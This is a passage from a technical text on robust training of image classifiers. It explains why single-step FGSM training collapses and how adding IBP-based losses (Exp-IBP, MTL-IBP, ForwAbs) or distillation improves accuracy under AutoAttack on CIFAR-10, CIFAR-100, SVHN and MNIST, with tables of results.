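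It happens because FGSM uses the slope at a single point. If the slope changes inside the box, the attack can land on a harmless point, and training on it may not fix the harmful ones. In the two-input network, FGSM reaches (−1, −1), where the second neuron is off. Doubling that neuron's output weight, from −1 to −2, lowers the margin at the worst corner from 0.25 to −2.75, so the network is no longer robust, but the FGSM loss stays at 0.10. The IBP loss rises from 1.14 to 3.77, so including it in the training loss, even with a small weight, would discourage such a step.

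De Palma and colleagues tested this idea in their 2024 study of empirical robustness, using the same 18-layer network on which they compared Exp-IBP and MTL-IBP. When they trained it on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with plain FGSM, accuracy under PGD collapsed about halfway through training at a perturbation radius of 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. Adding the IBP loss through either MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented the collapse at both radii when α was large enough.

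They then used N-FGSM, a stronger single-step method that adds random noise before the step. It avoids the collapse at small radii but not at large ones. In the experiment below, they trained CNN7 for 160 epochs and chose α on held-out images. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, averaged over five runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 16/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 24/255 (%) | CIFAR-100, 24/255 (%) |
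|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Exp-IBP with N-FGSM | 38.44 | 20.72 | 14.79 | 3.25 |
| IBP | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 | 5.52 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |

On CIFAR-10, Exp-IBP beats five-step PGD at every radius while using a single-step attack. Plain IBP, which uses no attack, does best at 16/255 and above. On CIFAR-100, both Exp-IBP and IBP fall well short of PGD. Tuning for attack resistance at large radii also lowered standard accuracy considerably.

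The α tuned for attack resistance with Exp-IBP was 0.005 at 8/255 and 0.75 at 24/255. For certified accuracy at 8/255 on the same architecture, the original expressive-loss paper had used 0.5, a hundred times the value tuned for attack resistance at that radius. These differences are good evidence that an adjustable coefficient is useful, since the best balance depends on the goal as well as the radius. The 0.75 is also a rare case where a value in the upper half of the range is useful.

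Exp-IBP has benefits beyond preventing the collapse. On a five-layer network at 24/255, where N-FGSM did not collapse, Exp-IBP still did significantly better than N-FGSM and matched ten-step PGD.

These experiments also show an exception to the claim that the formula makes little difference. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the 18-layer network trained stably with N-FGSM alone, but adding the IBP loss through MTL-IBP caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255. The tuned α was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ for MTL-IBP and 0.002 for Exp-IBP. At the start of training, this network's IBP loss is more than ten billion times that of CNN7, which worsens the instability of MTL-IBP described earlier.

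This use does not require an expressive loss either. De Palma and colleagues also designed ForwAbs, a penalty that passes the radius through the absolute values of the weights and ignores the activations. It needs one extra forward pass, half the extra computation of IBP, and it never becomes the IBP loss. It still prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 and reached 14.39% at 24/255, close to Exp-IBP. The methods share a pressure towards smaller interval bounds.

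Later experiments improved attack resistance with a different method, distillation. CC-Dist raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 from 69.03% to 70.62%, still below its teacher's 73.26%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the AD-CERT student reached 94.64%, above its teacher's 93.83%.

### Other architectures and compressed networks

The interpolation does not depend on ReLU networks, although most of this evidence comes from them. IBP works with any activation that never decreases, and De Palma tested CNN7 with the hyperbolic tangent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. With CROWN as the verifier, CC-IBP reached 71.29% standard and 47.39% certified accuracy, and CC-Dist reached 72.38% and 49.42%. On an 18-layer residual network, using the teacher raised certified accuracy from 52.88% to 53.63%. De Palma and colleagues also found that expressive losses prevent catastrophic overfitting in a network with SoftPlus,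 a smooth version of ReLU.

SABR has carried the range to other tasks, including the image-reconstruction networks mentioned earlier. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) uses it to train a network that should stay robust after compression. For each of several compressed versions of the network, the method computes

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{SABR}}$$

and averages the results. Here λ plays the role of κ in the older IBP recipes, and the path from attack to bound lies inside the SABR term.
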